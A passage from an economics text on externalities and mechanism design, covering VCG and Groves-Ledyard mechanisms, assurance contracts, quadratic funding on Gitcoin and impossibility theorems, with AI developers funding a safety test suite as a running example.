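Each firm does better by taking part, whatever the other does, so both pay and the inventor collects $58 million, or almost $60 million with a smaller discount. Both firms would prefer that neither took part, so the game has the same structure as the pesticide game between Anil and Bala.

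A participation constraint requires that nobody be worse off taking part in a mechanism than staying out. In most models, people who stay out are unaffected by what the others do, but here the inventor decides how bad staying out will be. Jehiel and colleagues show that the most the inventor can earn is the sum of every buyer's worst possible loss, plus the gain in total surplus from the best possible sale if that gain is positive. In the example, a sale would lower the two firms' combined profit by $20 million, so the inventor earns $60 million by not selling. If the firm that didn't buy would lose only $4 million, a sale would raise combined profit by $6 million, and the inventor would sell for $4 million + $4 million + $6 million = $14 million.

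With full information, this mechanism always leads to the efficient outcome for the parties involved, but it leaves the two firms $60 million poorer than they would have been without the invention. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes the seller as exploiting the buyers' "worst fears". Efficiency is a weak reason to favor the mechanism here, because people who expect to make money this way have an incentive to create new threats.

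The title refers to Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would acquire them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments, including $700 million in American aid in 1994, half of it for dismantling the weapons. The episode resembles the model, but Ukraine also had its own reason to disarm, since one estimate put the cost of maintaining a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year.

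Private information weakens the efficiency result. Suppose the inventor doesn't know whether a buyer would use the licence to hurt its rival. The harm is equally likely to be zero or $30 million, and the buyer's own gain is $20 million, the highest the inventor thinks possible. A buyer's willingness to pay doesn't depend on the harm it would do, so the inventor can only use the average harm, $15 million. It sells, and if the harm turns out to be $30 million, the two firms together lose $10 million. In other cases the inventor misses a worthwhile sale by holding out for a higher price.

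The mechanism also depends on the seller's ability to commit to its threats. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) considers owners who can't commit and can resell the item until a deadline. In one example with four firms, firm 1 would gain 6.5 from using the item and harm nobody. Firm 2 would gain 10.1 but harm the others by 4 in total, for a net gain of only 6.1. Firm 2 ends up with the item whoever owned it first, because traders can leave firms that object out of the deal. As the Coase theorem predicts, the outcome doesn't depend on who starts with the item, but contrary to the theorem, it is inefficient. It becomes efficient if every firm can veto every sale.

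Firms under threat can also free-ride on each other. Suppose an entrant would gain $10 million from winning a licence at auction, and each of two established firms would lose $30 million. Either established firm would pay $10 million to keep the entrant out, but each would rather the other paid. Keeping out the entrant is a best-shot public good, like the storm forecast in the previous section. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that an established firm may stay away from the auction so that the other has to outbid the entrant.

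### Contracts that hurt those who don't sign

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) puts many such cases into one model. A central party, such as a monopolist or a corporate raider, offers contracts to several others, and each contract affects people who haven't signed it. If the offers are public and each covers only one signer's own trade, the central party's profit is total surplus minus what the others could get by refusing. The central party may therefore accept a smaller total surplus if that makes refusing less attractive.

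In one of Segal's examples, a monopolist tries to keep out a competitor. Suppose it earns $7 from each of three buyers. A more efficient rival would enter if at least two buyers were free to switch, and each buyer who switched would save $9. Without contracts, the rival enters and the buyers save $27. But the monopolist can offer two buyers slightly more than $9 each to promise never to switch. Both accept, and the rival stays away. The monopolist earns $21 and pays out about $18, so it keeps about $3. The third buyer gets nothing. Together, the monopolist and the buyers have $21 instead of $27, even though everyone who signed a contract gained from it. These totals, like Segal's measure of surplus, leave out people who aren't offered contracts, such as the rival.

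Segal finds that public contracts lead to too much trade when they harm people who don't sign, and too little when they help those people. With private offers, the distortion depends instead on how each deal affects the other parties at the efficient outcome, including those who have signed. For example, a manufacturer that secretly sells a licence to one firm can't assure that firm that it won't later sell to a competitor.

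The distortion disappears if the central party can make each trade depend on everyone's response. It then chooses the trades with the largest total surplus and threatens the harshest available outcome for anyone who refuses, as the inventor did. So broad powers to write contracts can improve efficiency while making the central party richer at the others' expense.

### Bargaining in a small group

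A few firms can negotiate more easily than the 400 households by the river could, and each may also bear more of the harm it causes. Suppose the dye makers own the fishery in equal shares. Each then bears 20/*N* dollars of the harm from each barrel it makes, and together they make (80*N* − 20)/(*N* + 1) barrels. Four owners make the efficient 60 barrels. A single owner makes only 30, the same as if it paid the $20 tax. Bearing the full harm leads a firm to the efficient output only if it doesn't also gain by raising the price.

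The main danger in a small group is that one member can block a deal. Cournot also studied sellers whose goods are useful only together, such as copper and zinc for making brass. The same reasoning applies to a builder who needs permission from several landowners. Suppose the project costs the landowners nothing, and its value to the builder is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $120. The landowners don't know the value, and each names a price for permission.

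If the landowners' prices add up to *P*, the builder goes ahead with probability (120 − *P*)/120. A landowner who raises his price earns more if the builder goes ahead but makes that less likely, and he does best when his price equals 120 − *P*. If all *N* landowners charge this price, the total is *P* = 120*N*/(*N* + 1).

| Landowners who must agree | Total price | Chance that the project goes ahead |
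|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 50% |
| 2 | $80 | 33% |
| 3 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $109 | 9% |

The fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) also appeared in the formula for dye output, but here more participants make things worse. More sellers of the same good compete with each other, while each extra person with a veto adds another charge. If three landowners let one agent set a single price, the total price falls from $90 to $60 and their combined expected income rises from $22.50 to $30. Veto rights therefore have a drawback to weigh against their benefit in the resale example, where they made traders take account of the firms a trade would harm.

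A member of the group may also skip the negotiation and let the others pay. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson asked in 2000 whether this undermines the Coase theorem. In their model, people first decide separately whether to join the negotiation. Those who join then bargain at no cost and reach the best deal for themselves.

Suppose three AI developers each value a public suite of safety tests at $6 million, and the suite costs $10 million. If two attend a meeting about funding it, they will build it and split the cost, but each developer would prefer to be the one who stays away. If they can't agree on who that is, each may attend with some probability *p*.

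1. If exactly one other developer attends, joining leads to the suite and gains $6 million − $5 million = $1 million. The chance of this is 2*p*(1 − *p*).
2. If both others attend, they will build the suite anyway, so joining only costs the newcomer a third of $10 million, or $3.33 million. The chance of this is *p*².
3. If nobody else attends, joining makes no difference. A developer is therefore indifferent when 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1 = *p*² × 3.33, which gives *p* = 3/8.

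At least two developers then attend only 32% of the time, even though the talks cost nothing and always succeed once enough developers attend. With six developers and a $20 million suite, the figure falls to about 8%.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would solve this if the developers could commit to not building the suite when someone refuses. Each of the three would then pay $3.33 million for a suite worth $6 million to it, and none could get the suite by refusing. Without that commitment, the other two could still gain $1 million each by building the suite themselves after one refused, so a developer who expects them to do so will refuse.

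Unanimity is practical only in small groups. If each party has a 1% chance of failing to reply for some unrelated reason, such as a lost message, three parties will all reply 97% of the time. With a thousand parties, the chance is about one in 23,000. Segal proves a general version of this. If the number of parties grows faster than such errors become rare, each party matters so little that inefficiency returns, even when the central party can make every trade depend on everyone's response.

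The result for three developers also assumes that a developer who stays out can't join later. Gomes's *Multilateral contracting with externalities* studies parties who can write and renegotiate contracts over time. It finds no delay in bargaining if an agreement among all parties is efficient, as it would be for the test suite. If such an agreement isn't efficient and outsiders benefit from other people's contracts, delays arise, and some of the loss can remain even as the cost of bargaining falls to zero.

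## Which mechanisms can find out what a public good is worth and pay for it?

In the previous section, we described contracts for funding the test suite and assumed that everyone knew what the suite was worth to each developer. An agency usually doesn't know this, and developers will understate what the suite is worth to them if reporting a higher value means paying more.

The agency could try countless sets of rules, from a single sealed report to many rounds of bids. The revelation principle, which several economists proved in the 1970s, makes the search manageable. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism that asks people for their values and has an equilibrium in which they answer honestly and the outcome is the same.

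Suppose two bidders compete in a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids half of its value. The auctioneer could instead ask both for their values and enter half of each answer as that bidder's bid. A bidder who lied would only replace its best bid with a worse one, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the same bidder wins at the same price.

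The revelation principle implies that if no mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium can achieve a result, no mechanism can. But it doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium, and it assumes that whoever runs the mechanism keeps their word. For example, a bidder who reports a value of $90 has to trust the auctioneer to enter a bid of $45 on their behalf.

### The Clarke pivot mechanism

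In 1971 Edward Clarke described a mechanism that gives developers no reason to understate their values. As before, the suite costs $12 million and is worth $9 million to developer A, $5 million to B and $2 million to C. The agency announces that if it builds the suite, each developer will pay an equal share of the cost, $4 million. A developer's net value is its reported value minus this share.

1. The agency adds up the net values and builds the suite if the total is at least zero.
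2. For each developer, it works out what it would have decided from the other two reports alone.
3. If a developer's report changed the decision, that developer is "pivotal" and pays the agency the amount that the change costs the other two.

The table shows the result in millions of dollars when all three are honest.

| | Value | Net value | Net value to the other two | Extra payment | Final gain |
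|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **B** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 2 | −2 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

The net values add up to $4 million, so the agency builds the suite. Without A, the total would be −$1 million and the agency wouldn't build it, so A pays an extra $1 million. Neither B nor C changes the decision.

A will pay $5 million for the suite if it reports any value of at least $5 million. If it reports less, the project will stop and A will go without a suite it values at $9 million. If the suite were worth only $4.5 million to A, an honest report would stop the project. A would have no reason to exaggerate, because it would then pay $500,000 more than the suite is worth to it.

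B pays $4 million for a suite it values at $5 million. B could stop the project only by reporting a value below $1 million, and would then owe the $3 million that the other two lost. C would prefer no suite, but even reporting a value of zero wouldn't stop the project. C would have to claim that the suite would do it more than $2 million of harm, and would then owe $6 million.

So no developer can gain by lying, whatever the others report, which makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, because a developer doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

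The mechanism in this example also fails to balance its budget, because the agency collects $13 million for a suite that costs $12 million. It violates the participation constraint too, because C pays $4 million for a suite it values at $2 million.

Returning the extra $1 million would bring back the incentive to lie. If the agency split it equally, B could double its refund by reporting $4 million instead of $5 million, because A's extra payment would rise to $2 million. Cost shares of $7 million, $4 million and $1 million would remove both faults in this case, since all three developers would gain and nobody would be pivotal. But to set those shares, the agency would need to know roughly what the suite was worth to each developer before it asked.

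### The general formula

Clarke's mechanism belongs to a family known as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG. Suppose the agency chooses among several options, such as different sizes of test suite. Let *vᵢ*(*k*) be the value that participant *i* reports for option *k*, after paying its share of the cost. The agency picks the option *k*\* with the largest total value, and participant *i* makes an extra payment of

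*tᵢ* = maxₖ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*k*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*k*\*).

The first term is the most the others could have had if the agency had ignored *i*, and the second is what they actually get. Subtracting this payment from *i*'s own value leaves

*vᵢ*(*k*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*k*\*) − maxₖ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*k*).

Participant *i*'s report can't affect the last term. The other two add up to everyone's total value, which the agency maximises. If *i* reports honestly, the agency therefore makes the choice *i* would want.

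The same formula covers auctions. If the agency had a single item to sell, worth 9, 5 and 2 to the three developers, A would win and pay 5, the value B would otherwise have got from it. In 1961, William Vickrey analysed this auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont later showed that only mechanisms of this type both lead to efficient decisions and make honesty a dominant strategy. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) nevertheless calls the system fragile to collusion and risky for participants. Suppose the suite is worth $5 million each to A and B and nothing to C. It isn't worth building, and the agency wouldn't build it if everyone reported honestly. But if A and B both report $10 million, the agency builds it. Neither is pivotal, because the other's inflated report would have been enough to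 get the suite built. They gain $1 million each, and C loses $4 million.

### Do people tell the truth?

Participants in Clarke's mechanism often fail to see that honesty is their best choice. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier experiments with the mechanism. Greg Attiyeh and colleagues explained the rules to groups of five or ten people, who bid truthfully less than 10% of the time. Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori raised the share of truthful bids from 16% to 47% by also giving people tables of the payoffs.

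One difficulty is that people often lose nothing by lying. C, for instance, loses the same amount whether it reports $2 million or zero. Timothy Cason and colleagues compared Clarke's mechanism with a related one whose only equilibrium is the honest outcome, and people chose their dominant strategy significantly more often in the second.

Homma and colleagues had pairs of students decide on a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other. Half of the 80 students used Clarke's mechanism. The rest made voluntary offers, and the project went ahead only if the offers covered its cost. All the students saw only payoff tables, which included their partner's payoffs.

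Under Clarke's mechanism, both students chose a dominant strategy in 61% of pairs, and at least 370 of 400 pairs carried out the project, compared with 316 of 400 under voluntary offers. But voluntary offers gave students more of the possible surplus on average, because when students played Clarke's mechanism honestly, the first ended up worse off and the second had to make an extra payment.

This comparison favours voluntary offers, because each student knew what the project was worth to the other. In that situation, an agency has little need for Clarke's mechanism. When Paul Healy tested five public-good mechanisms on groups whose members knew only their own preferences, a VCG mechanism was the most efficient.

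A mechanism's format can matter as much as its incentives. Woerner tested a mechanism for crowdfunding products in which honesty is also a dominant strategy, and a dynamic version did better than a sealed-bid one.

### Balancing the budget

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by basing payments on a report's average effect on others instead of its actual effect. Suppose two developers would each pay half of the suite's $12 million cost. The suite is equally likely to be worth $4 million or $10 million to each, so a developer would lose $2 million or gain $4 million. Building is efficient if at least one of them values the suite at $10 million.

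If a developer reports the high value, the agency always builds the suite, which is worth $1 million to the other developer on average. If it reports the low value, the agency builds only when the other reports the high value, which is worth $2 million to the other on average. Each developer receives the average for its own report from the other developer. The payments cancel when the reports match. When the reports differ, the developer with the high report pays the other a net $1 million.

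No money is left over, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. A developer with the high value gains $3.5 million on average by reporting honestly and $2.5 million by reporting the low value. But honesty is no longer best in every case, because if this developer thought the other was more than 75% likely to report the high value, it would do better to report the low value and collect the $1 million. The agency therefore needs to know what the developers believe about each other. The participation constraint can still fail, since a developer with the low value loses $500,000 on average.

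Theodore Groves and John Ledyard had taken a different approach in 1977, for goods that can come in any amount. Their mechanism requires no knowledge of anyone's beliefs. Each of *N* participants proposes an addition *xᵢ* to the supply, and the centre provides the sum, *X*, at a cost of *q* per unit. Participant *i* pays

*qX*/*N* + (*γ*/2)[((*N* − 1)/*N*)(*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² − *σᵢ*²],

where *μᵢ* is the average of the others' proposals and *σᵢ*² measures how much those proposals differ. The first part is an equal share of the cost. The second is a penalty for departing from the average, and *γ* sets its size. The last part is a rebate that balances the budget, whatever people propose.

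1. Participant *i* raises its proposal until one more unit is worth what it adds to *i*'s bill. The value of the last unit to *i* then equals *q*/*N* + *γ*((*N* − 1)/*N*)(*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*).
2. Add this up over all participants. Some propose more than the others' average and some less, and these differences sum to zero.
3. The values of the last unit therefore add up to *q*, which is Samuelson's condition for an efficient supply.

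The Groves-Ledyard mechanism is efficient only in Nash equilibrium, so each participant has to find the best proposal given everyone else's. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested whether participants would. Groups of five Caltech students played 25 paid rounds with a weak penalty and about as many with a strong one. The efficient supply was five units.

| | Weak penalty (*γ* = 1) | Strong penalty (*γ* = 100) |
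|---|---|---|
| **Proposals that matched the equilibrium** | 38% | 80% |
| **Rounds with exactly five units** | 28% | 47% |
| **Average supply** | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| **Efficiency** | 91.1% | 97.7% |

With the weak penalty, a student often lost almost nothing by making a wrong proposal. Efficiency stayed high because being one unit off did little harm, and because the penalties students paid went to other students.

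These results are much better than people usually achieve through voluntary gifts, but the students had detailed payoff tables and many rounds to learn from. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) summarize the experiments more cautiously, saying that the mechanism gets close to equilibrium under some parameter values. Chen and Plott also warn that if the penalty is too high, the process may stop responding to what people want.

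A strong penalty also makes everyone pay about the same. One student in each group lost a franc (the experiment's currency) for every unit of the good. In equilibrium with the strong penalty, this student still paid a fifth of the cost and ended up 10 francs worse off than with no public good.

### Refunds with a bonus

An assurance contract meets the participation constraint by asking for voluntary pledges. If the pledges reach a target, the organiser collects them and provides the good. Otherwise, nobody pays. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, but people may still pledge nothing because they expect others to do the same. To counter this, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1998 paying a bonus to everyone who pledged to a campaign that fails.

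In the previous section's example, three developers each value a $10 million suite at $6 million. A testing firm could offer to build it if all three sign up to pay $3.5 million each. If anyone refuses, the firm pays $100,000 to each developer that signed. A developer that signs gains $2.5 million if the other two also sign, and $100,000 if either refuses. Signing is best either way, so all three sign, and the firm earns $500,000 without having to make any of the $100,000 payments. As with the developers' own contract in that example, this works only if a refusal ends the project.

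The firm must also know enough about the developers' values to choose a suitable price. In more realistic campaigns, people value the project differently and choose how much to pledge, so they can still fail to reach the target. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested how well bonuses work under these conditions in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for each project. A project was worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each person, and nobody knew anyone else's value. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost.

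Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly usually missed the target by a wide margin. A 20% bonus for pledges made in the first half raised the success rate by more than 50%. People kept pledging in the second half, when they could no longer earn a bonus. When late pledges also qualified, many people waited until the last moment, which caused some campaigns to fail. The gains from the extra successes were large enough to cover the bonuses paid when campaigns failed. An earlier experiment by Cason and Zubrickas also found that bonuses helped when people could choose among several projects.

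Tabarrok's method suits a project with a definite cost, such as a bridge. Buterin and colleagues object that it can still badly underfund a public good whose value rises smoothly with spending. A campaign might succeed in raising $1 million for safety research when the efficient amount was $10 million.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues propose a formula for goods that can use any amount of money, for sponsors who don't know which projects to support. If people give amounts *c₁*, *c₂* and so on to a project, it receives

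*F* = (√*c₁* + √*c₂* + …)².

The sponsor pays the difference between *F* and the gifts. Each project in the table attracts $100 in gifts.

| Donors | Gift from each | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 | $25 | $400 | $300 |
| 25 | $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 100 | $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The match grows with the number of donors because free-riding also grows. If 25 people give equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them brings the project about $25. Each person then gives until $25 of extra funding is worth $1 to them, so the last dollar of funding is worth 4 cents to each person and $1 to all 25 together. More generally, a donor who gives *cᵢ* stops where the last dollar of funding is worth √*cᵢ*/(√*c₁* + √*c₂* + …) to them. These fractions add up to 1, so Samuelson's condition holds. Ordinary matching schemes use the same ratio for everyone,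 as when New York City matched small campaign donations six to one.

The result again describes a Nash equilibrium, this time among selfish donors, and assumes a sponsor who can pay any match. No donor loses by giving, but someone has to fund the match. If taxes fund it, people who don't benefit from the projects may still have to pay, and donors who consider their own tax bills may give less.

To limit the cost, a sponsor can set a project's funding at *α* times the amount given by the formula plus (1 − *α*) times the sum of the gifts. Funding then stops when the last dollar is worth about 1/*α* dollars to everyone together, or about $10 if *α* is 0.1. With no match, funding for a project with 100 identical beneficiaries would stop when the last dollar is worth $100 to them together.

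### Evidence from Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that mainly funds open-source software, has run the most trials. In each round, donors choose among projects the organisers have vetted, and sponsors provide a fixed matching pool, usually of $50,000 to $200,000. Gitcoin calculates each project's match and scales all the matches to fit the pool. If the second and third projects in the table shared a pool of $900, they would get $100 and $800 instead of $300 and $2,400.

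When the matching pool is fixed, more matching money for one project leaves less for the others. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) found that the quadratic funding formula used up Gitcoin's matching funds early in the rounds, partly because donors spread small gifts over many projects. It also found many projects backing each other, which could be a strategy for attracting more matching money.

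For *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six said the formula favoured the most popular projects too much, and several called it a "popularity contest". One of the six added that donors would lose interest in a project after it had attracted attention once or twice without delivering.

The selfish-donor assumption helps explain the complaint. Suppose one project benefits two people, and another benefits only one person, who has a hundred friends. If the friends donate for his sake, the formula counts them as a hundred more beneficiaries, and most of the pool goes to the less useful project. A project may therefore gain more from marketing than from improving its work.

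Miller and colleagues designed a fix that rewards agreement between different groups of donors. The original match sums over pairs of donors, while theirs sums over pairs of groups. If the 25 donors who each gave $4 belong to five separate groups of five, the match before scaling falls from $2,400 to $400. If they all belong to one group, it falls to zero. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported.

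Organisers used the new formula, or a blend of the old and new formulas, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. All eight managers thought the new formula distributed money better. One pointed out that it penalises people who independently recognise the same good projects, and four worried that people had less reason to take part. In simulations with 25 donors who cared about each other, the new formula led to higher welfare.

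This evidence comes from the formula's designers and a handful of interviews. It is good evidence that organisers preferred the repair, but it doesn't show whether the money went to more valuable projects.

### Fake donors and real colluders

A single donor who gives $100 attracts no match, but if he poses as a hundred people who give $1 each, he attracts a match of $9,900. Limiting the match doesn't prevent this. If *α* is 0.1 and someone gives his own project $1 under each of 20 identities, he pays $20 and the project receives $58.

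Collusion among real people is harder to sustain. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and share the roughly $1.1 million it receives. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only about $200 from his share. But the collusion can still work if the group can check who paid, or if an organiser pays donors only after seeing their gifts.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of using fake identities to attack quadratic voting, in which each voter's number of votes is the square root of their holdings. It replays past votes in five online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. An attacker who could split tokens among any number of accounts would need between $6,400 and $74,900 on average to match the honest voters. With one vote per token, the cost would be more than a thousand times higher. The estimates concern voting rather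 than funding, and they assume that honest voters don't react to the attack. They are strong evidence against a square-root rule where one person can hold many accounts, but they don't count against it where organisers can verify identities.

In its first matching round, Gitcoin checked donors by the age of their accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It later introduced Gitcoin Passport, which *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes as requiring one or more social media accounts and a payment in tokens. Such checks make it harder to create fake donors, but they don't show whether real donors decided independently.

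## What can no mechanism guarantee?

Every mechanism in the previous section had a drawback. For example, Clarke's mechanism collected more money than the suite cost, and the one that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed to balance the budget could leave a developer worse off for taking part. Economists have proved that no mechanism can avoid all of these faults at once.

### Honesty, efficiency and a balanced budget

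Suppose only developers A and B are interested in the $12 million suite, and each could value it at anything from zero to $12 million. The table shows total surplus, in millions of dollars, in four possible cases if the agency always makes the efficient decision.

| | B values it at 4 | B values it at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A values it at 4** | 0 (not built) | 2 |
| **A values it at 10** | 2 | 8 |

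Laffont and Green (1977) showed in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that the agency needs a VCG mechanism to do this while making honesty a dominant strategy. Each developer's final gain is then total surplus minus a charge that its own report can't affect.

1. A's charge can depend only on B's report, and B's charge only on A's report.
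2. If the budget balances, the two gains add up to total surplus. Since each gain is total surplus minus a charge, the two charges must also add up to total surplus.
3. Total surplus would then be the sum of one number that depends only on A's value and another that depends only on B's. Raising A's value from 4 to 10 would add the same amount whatever B's value was. But in the table it adds 2 if B's value is 4, and 6 if B's value is 10. The budget therefore can't balance in every case.

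To give A a reason to report honestly, the mechanism has to make A gain or lose the full amount by which its report changes the total. It has to do the same for B, but there is only one total to divide between them.

Hurwicz showed in 1972 that people who trade ordinary private goods face a similar conflict. *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extended the result to economies with public goods and externalities. The result holds unless the participants fall into separate groups with no possible conflict of interest between them. *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (Walker, 1980) had already shown that the failure in public decisions occurs for almost all combinations of preferences.

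A mechanism can fail this often without losing much each time. Clarke's mechanism usually leaves little money over in a large group, because hardly anyone is pivotal. The agency can also give that money to a charity, so that the developers' loss isn't a loss to society.

### One buyer and one seller

If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, a mechanism can be efficient and balance its budget. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that it can't also satisfy the participation constraint when one person has something to sell to another and their values for it vary continuously over ranges that overlap.

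Suppose Erika's and Peter's values for the piano are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and each knows only their own. Let *c* be her value and *v* his, in thousands of dollars, so both lie between 0 and 1. Half the time, Peter values the piano more than Erika does, by an average of 1/3. Full efficiency would therefore yield an expected gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about $167.

1. If Peter gets the piano whenever *v* > *c*, his chance of getting it is *v*.
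2. If his value is slightly higher than *v*, he can still act as if it were *v*. He then gets the same deal, but the piano is worth a little more to him. To keep him honest, the mechanism must let his expected gain rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of getting the piano. Starting from zero, this adds up to at least *v*²/2, which is 1/6 on average.
3. Erika sells with probability 1 − *c*, so by the same argument she needs at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which is also 1/6 on average.
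4. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Economists call these gains information rents. A mechanism can reduce them by giving up the least valuable sales. Suppose the buyer and seller trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least *g*. The rents then total (1 − *g*)³/3, while trade creates gains of (1 − *g*)²(1 + 2*g*)/6. The gains cover the rents only if *g* is at least 1/4. At *g* = 1/4, the expected gain from trade is 9/64, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rule that covers its rents does better.

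| | Chance of a sale | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Full efficiency** | 50% | 1/6, or $167 |
| **Best voluntary mechanism without a subsidy** | 28% | 9/64, or $141 |
| **Fixed price of $500** | 25% | 1/8, or $125 |

In the original example, the piano was worth $300 to Erika and $500 to Peter. The $200 gap is less than $250, so even the best mechanism wouldn't produce a sale. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied a simple procedure in which both sides name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, Erika would ask for $450 and Peter would offer about $417. This procedure achieves the full 9/64, so a mediator couldn't improve on it without outside money.

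A government could pay the $167 subsidy and gain the missing $26. But if raising each dollar wasted 40 cents, as in earlier examples, funding the subsidy would waste about $67.

Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, argue for a fixed price, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. If both traders' values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average secures at least half of the possible gains from trade, whatever the distribution, so whoever sets the price needs to know only that average.

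The impossibility disappears when everyone knows that a sale is worthwhile. If Erika's value were at most $400 and Peter's at least $600, they could always trade at $500. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) shows that partners can also allocate an asset efficiently if none of them owns too large a share. Suppose Erika and Peter each own half of the piano and one must buy the other out. Neither knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so overstating or understating their value is risky. The rents they need fall from $333 to $83, which is less than the expected gain, still $167. Loertscher and Marx (2024) find that when the two sides' ranges of possible values overlap, efficiency requires equal bargaining power but not equal ownership.

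### When a large group must agree

Adding traders makes a market for private goods more efficient, but adding people makes voluntary funding of a public good less efficient. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent. It proves that if people's values are private and independent, then under mild conditions the chance that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls to zero as the group grows.

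Suppose a flood barrier costs $40 per resident. Each resident is equally likely to value it at $100 or at nothing, and only that resident knows which. With three residents, the barrier costs $120, so it is worth building if at least two of them value it. They can agree to build it if at least two say they value it, and to split the cost among those who do. A resident who values the barrier then gains $35 on average by being honest and $25 by claiming it is worthless. Everyone is honest, nobody loses, and the decision is always efficient.

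With a hundred residents, the barrier costs $4,000 and is worth building if at least forty value it. One resident's report changes the decision only if exactly 39 of the other 99 value it, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. A resident who values the barrier at $100 therefore gains only about 87 cents on average by reporting honestly, and will pay only about that much. Fifty such residents would contribute about $43 of the $4,000.

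The mechanism can collect more by building less often, because residents then have more reason to fear that a low report will stop the project. The table shows the best result any voluntary mechanism can achieve if residents' payments must cover the cost.

| Residents | Chance that the barrier is worth building | Highest chance that a worthwhile barrier gets built |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
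| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | Less than 0.01% |

Large groups therefore generally need some compulsion to fund a public good. A flat charge of $40 on each of the hundred residents would pay for the barrier and raise total surplus by $1,000 on average. The government would need to know roughly what the barrier is worth to an average resident, but not what it is worth to each one. The half who don't value the barrier would each lose $40.

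A large group can fund a shared good without compulsion if it can exclude people who don't pay. A swimming pool with the same costs, and residents who value it the same way, could charge $90 for membership. About fifty residents would join, and their $4,500 in fees would cover the cost. If residents' values varied more widely, the fee would also keep out people who would have enjoyed the pool a little at no extra cost to anyone.

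A small group may not need compulsion, but it can still fail, since even Erika and Peter miss worthwhile deals. Participation may also be voluntary in name only, as it was for the two firms that paid an inventor to keep a patent off the market.

### Knowledge that matters to someone else

So far, each participant has known what the good was worth to them. An AI developer may instead know something that others don't about a danger they all face. Suppose developer A wants to release a tool that could help criminals break into computer networks. The release would earn A $10 million but cost A and two other developers *h* million dollars each. Only A knows *h*.

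The release is worthwhile if 3*h* is less than 10. An agency that knows A's profit can lead A to make the right decision by charging a release fee of $6.67 million, because A then gains from releasing the tool only if *h* is below 3.33.

Now suppose that only A knows its profit. Consider two cases.

| | A's profit | Loss to each developer | A's gain from release | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
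| **Minor danger** | $10m | $3m | $7m | +$1m |
| **Serious danger** | $12m | $5m | $7m | −$3m |

A should release the tool only in the first case. But its own gain is $7 million in both, so A has the same reason in each case to choose any combination of permission and payment the agency offers. The agency therefore can't use A's choices to tell the two cases apart.

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (1999, published 2001), Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that if one party's private information affects others' values and has more than one dimension, no incentive compatible mechanism is efficient except in special cases. The result doesn't assume a balanced budget or voluntary participation, so neither a subsidy nor compulsion would restore efficiency. In one of their examples, efficiency is impossible even when each person's information has only a very small effect on the other's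 value.

An externality alone doesn't cause this failure. Jehiel and Moldovanu explain in their later survey that VCG mechanisms remain efficient if each party knows how much every outcome would hurt it. The fishery in the dye example can report its own losses, but the other two developers can't report theirs because only A knows how dangerous the tool is.

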